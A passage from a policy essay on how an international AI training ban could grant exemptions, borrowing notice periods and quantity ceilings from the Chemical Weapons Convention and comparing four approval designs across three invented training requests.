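The Chemical Weapons Convention has to allow research on some of the most poisonous substances known, so it limits both the purpose and the quantity. The chemicals on its strictest list, Schedule 1, pose a high risk and have few commercial uses. The rules, reproduced in NACWC's *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000* (2000), let a country make or keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The types and amounts must be limited to what those purposes justify, and the country's total may not exceed one tonne at any time.

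The country can pass the chemicals only to other treaty members, which cannot pass them on to a third country, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*.

The checks get lighter as the amounts get smaller. In the United States, a site that makes more than a total of 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals must declare itself, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A company normally gives the government 45 days' notice before shipping any of these chemicals abroad. It needs to give only three days' notice to ship five milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical use, under BIS's *15 C.F.R. Part 710* (2006). A diagnostic laboratory can therefore get its sample within the week, and the government still knows where the sample went.

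An AI agreement could copy the graduated notice almost directly. A university might notify the technical body three days before a run just above the threshold and 45 days before one a hundred times larger. It could then start each run on the date it gave unless inspectors found a breach of the conditions.

The one-tonne ceiling would be harder to copy. It works a little like the oil quotas for North Korea, since it limits the damage even if a government lies about its purposes. A ceiling on each country's exempt computing could do the same. But a given number of operations produces a more capable model every year, whereas a gram of nerve agent is no deadlier than when the treaty took effect in 1997. The ceiling would also have to stop developers from combining their allowances into one large run.

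### Three requests under four designs

The MIRI draft would put the three requests below, whose sizes are invented, in three different categories. A university group wants to train a small language model with 2×10²¹ operations, which would take three days on eight H100s. A hospital wants to train a model to read its scans, using 5×10²² operations. A safety institute wants to train a series of increasingly large models to test whether a method for making them follow instructions still works on the largest. That takes 2×10²⁴ operations, or about three weeks on 1,000 H100s, and is over the ban's threshold.

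In this test, the standing exemption covers every run of up to 10²² operations, and runs of up to 10²³ operations for single-purpose medical models on monitored chips. The whitelist names types of model and training methods that anyone may use. Under approval by default, a request passes after 30 days unless a government formally refuses it. The technical body has 15 experts and decides by majority.

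| | Small university run | Hospital's scan reader | Large safety experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing exemption | Starts at once | Starts at once, and inspectors check it afterwards | Not covered |
| Whitelist | Starts at once if the method is listed | Starts at once if the model type is listed | Probably too new to be on the list |
| Approval by default | May wait 30 days for three days of work | Starts within 30 days unless a government refuses | Could pass because nobody finished reading it |
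| Majority vote | Waits for a vote on a trivial question | One hostile government cannot stop it | Gets a proper review, which one government cannot block |

For the university, the standing exemption is clearly best. Any application procedure would take more effort than the run itself, and thousands of requests would overwhelm the reviewers. A whitelist would suit academic work poorly because researchers often want to try methods that nobody has listed. The Council solved this problem in Iraq by listing the restricted goods instead of the approved ones. The drawback for AI research is that people could learn what to try from an exact public description of a forbidden training method.

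The hospital's case depends on how well the drafters define a medical model. A model that outlines tumours qualifies easily. If the hospital also wants it to write the report and answer the patient's questions, the model needs a general command of language, and "single-purpose" no longer describes it. A whitelist of approved model types would cover the tumour model just as well and give inspectors something more definite to check, but somebody would have to keep it up to date. In Iraq, one government could hold up even the approved lists, so a technical body should be able to add a model type by majority vote.

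Approval by default would help the hospital less than it appears to, because one government could still refuse on the last day, as under the UN's no-objection procedure. The 30-day deadline would therefore need a rule that the refusing government must either give reasons or have the support of a second government. Very short deadlines can also backfire, as they apparently did when American officials put Iraqi contracts on hold that they had not had time to read.

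For the safety experiment, silence should count as refusal. The run is large enough that a mistake might be permanent, and 30 days may not be enough to understand it. The institute should still get an answer by a fixed date, with reasons, so that it can change the design and apply again.

A majority vote deals with the hostile government. If each of 15 experts voted against 5% of requests at random, eight of them would almost never vote against the same one, so a refusal would mean that they shared a real concern. (It could also mean that their governments had told them how to vote, and an agreement that let governments instruct the experts would lose most of the benefit.)

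States may not accept such a body, however. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax an agreement, and expects governments to disagree with it. They might care more about unemployment than about AI escaping control, or be willing to take more risk than the experts, and they would see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty. Finke also recommends letting a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, so the experts would know that an outvoted power could leave before the next hard case came up.

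The Montreal Protocol's procedure for essential uses avoids part of this difficulty, because the technical panel advises and the governments decide. An AI agreement could let the experts' decision stand unless a majority of governments overturned it. The United States and China would probably still want a veto over runs as large as the safety institute's, but they would have less reason to insist on one for a hospital.

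Governments could also support large safety experiments without judging each one. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research, preferably done openly, and another minimum share to outside customers. Gan models a company that spends 5% on safety and finds that extra safety research does more good early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. On that reasoning, a nine-month hold on a safety experiment would do more harm than one on most other projects. Gan assumes that companies are racing ahead, so delay would do less harm under an agreement that had already stopped the largest runs.

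A required share would not solve the problem of definition. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share before knowing how well the research works, unless the research also makes models more capable. The safety institute's experiment might make them more capable.
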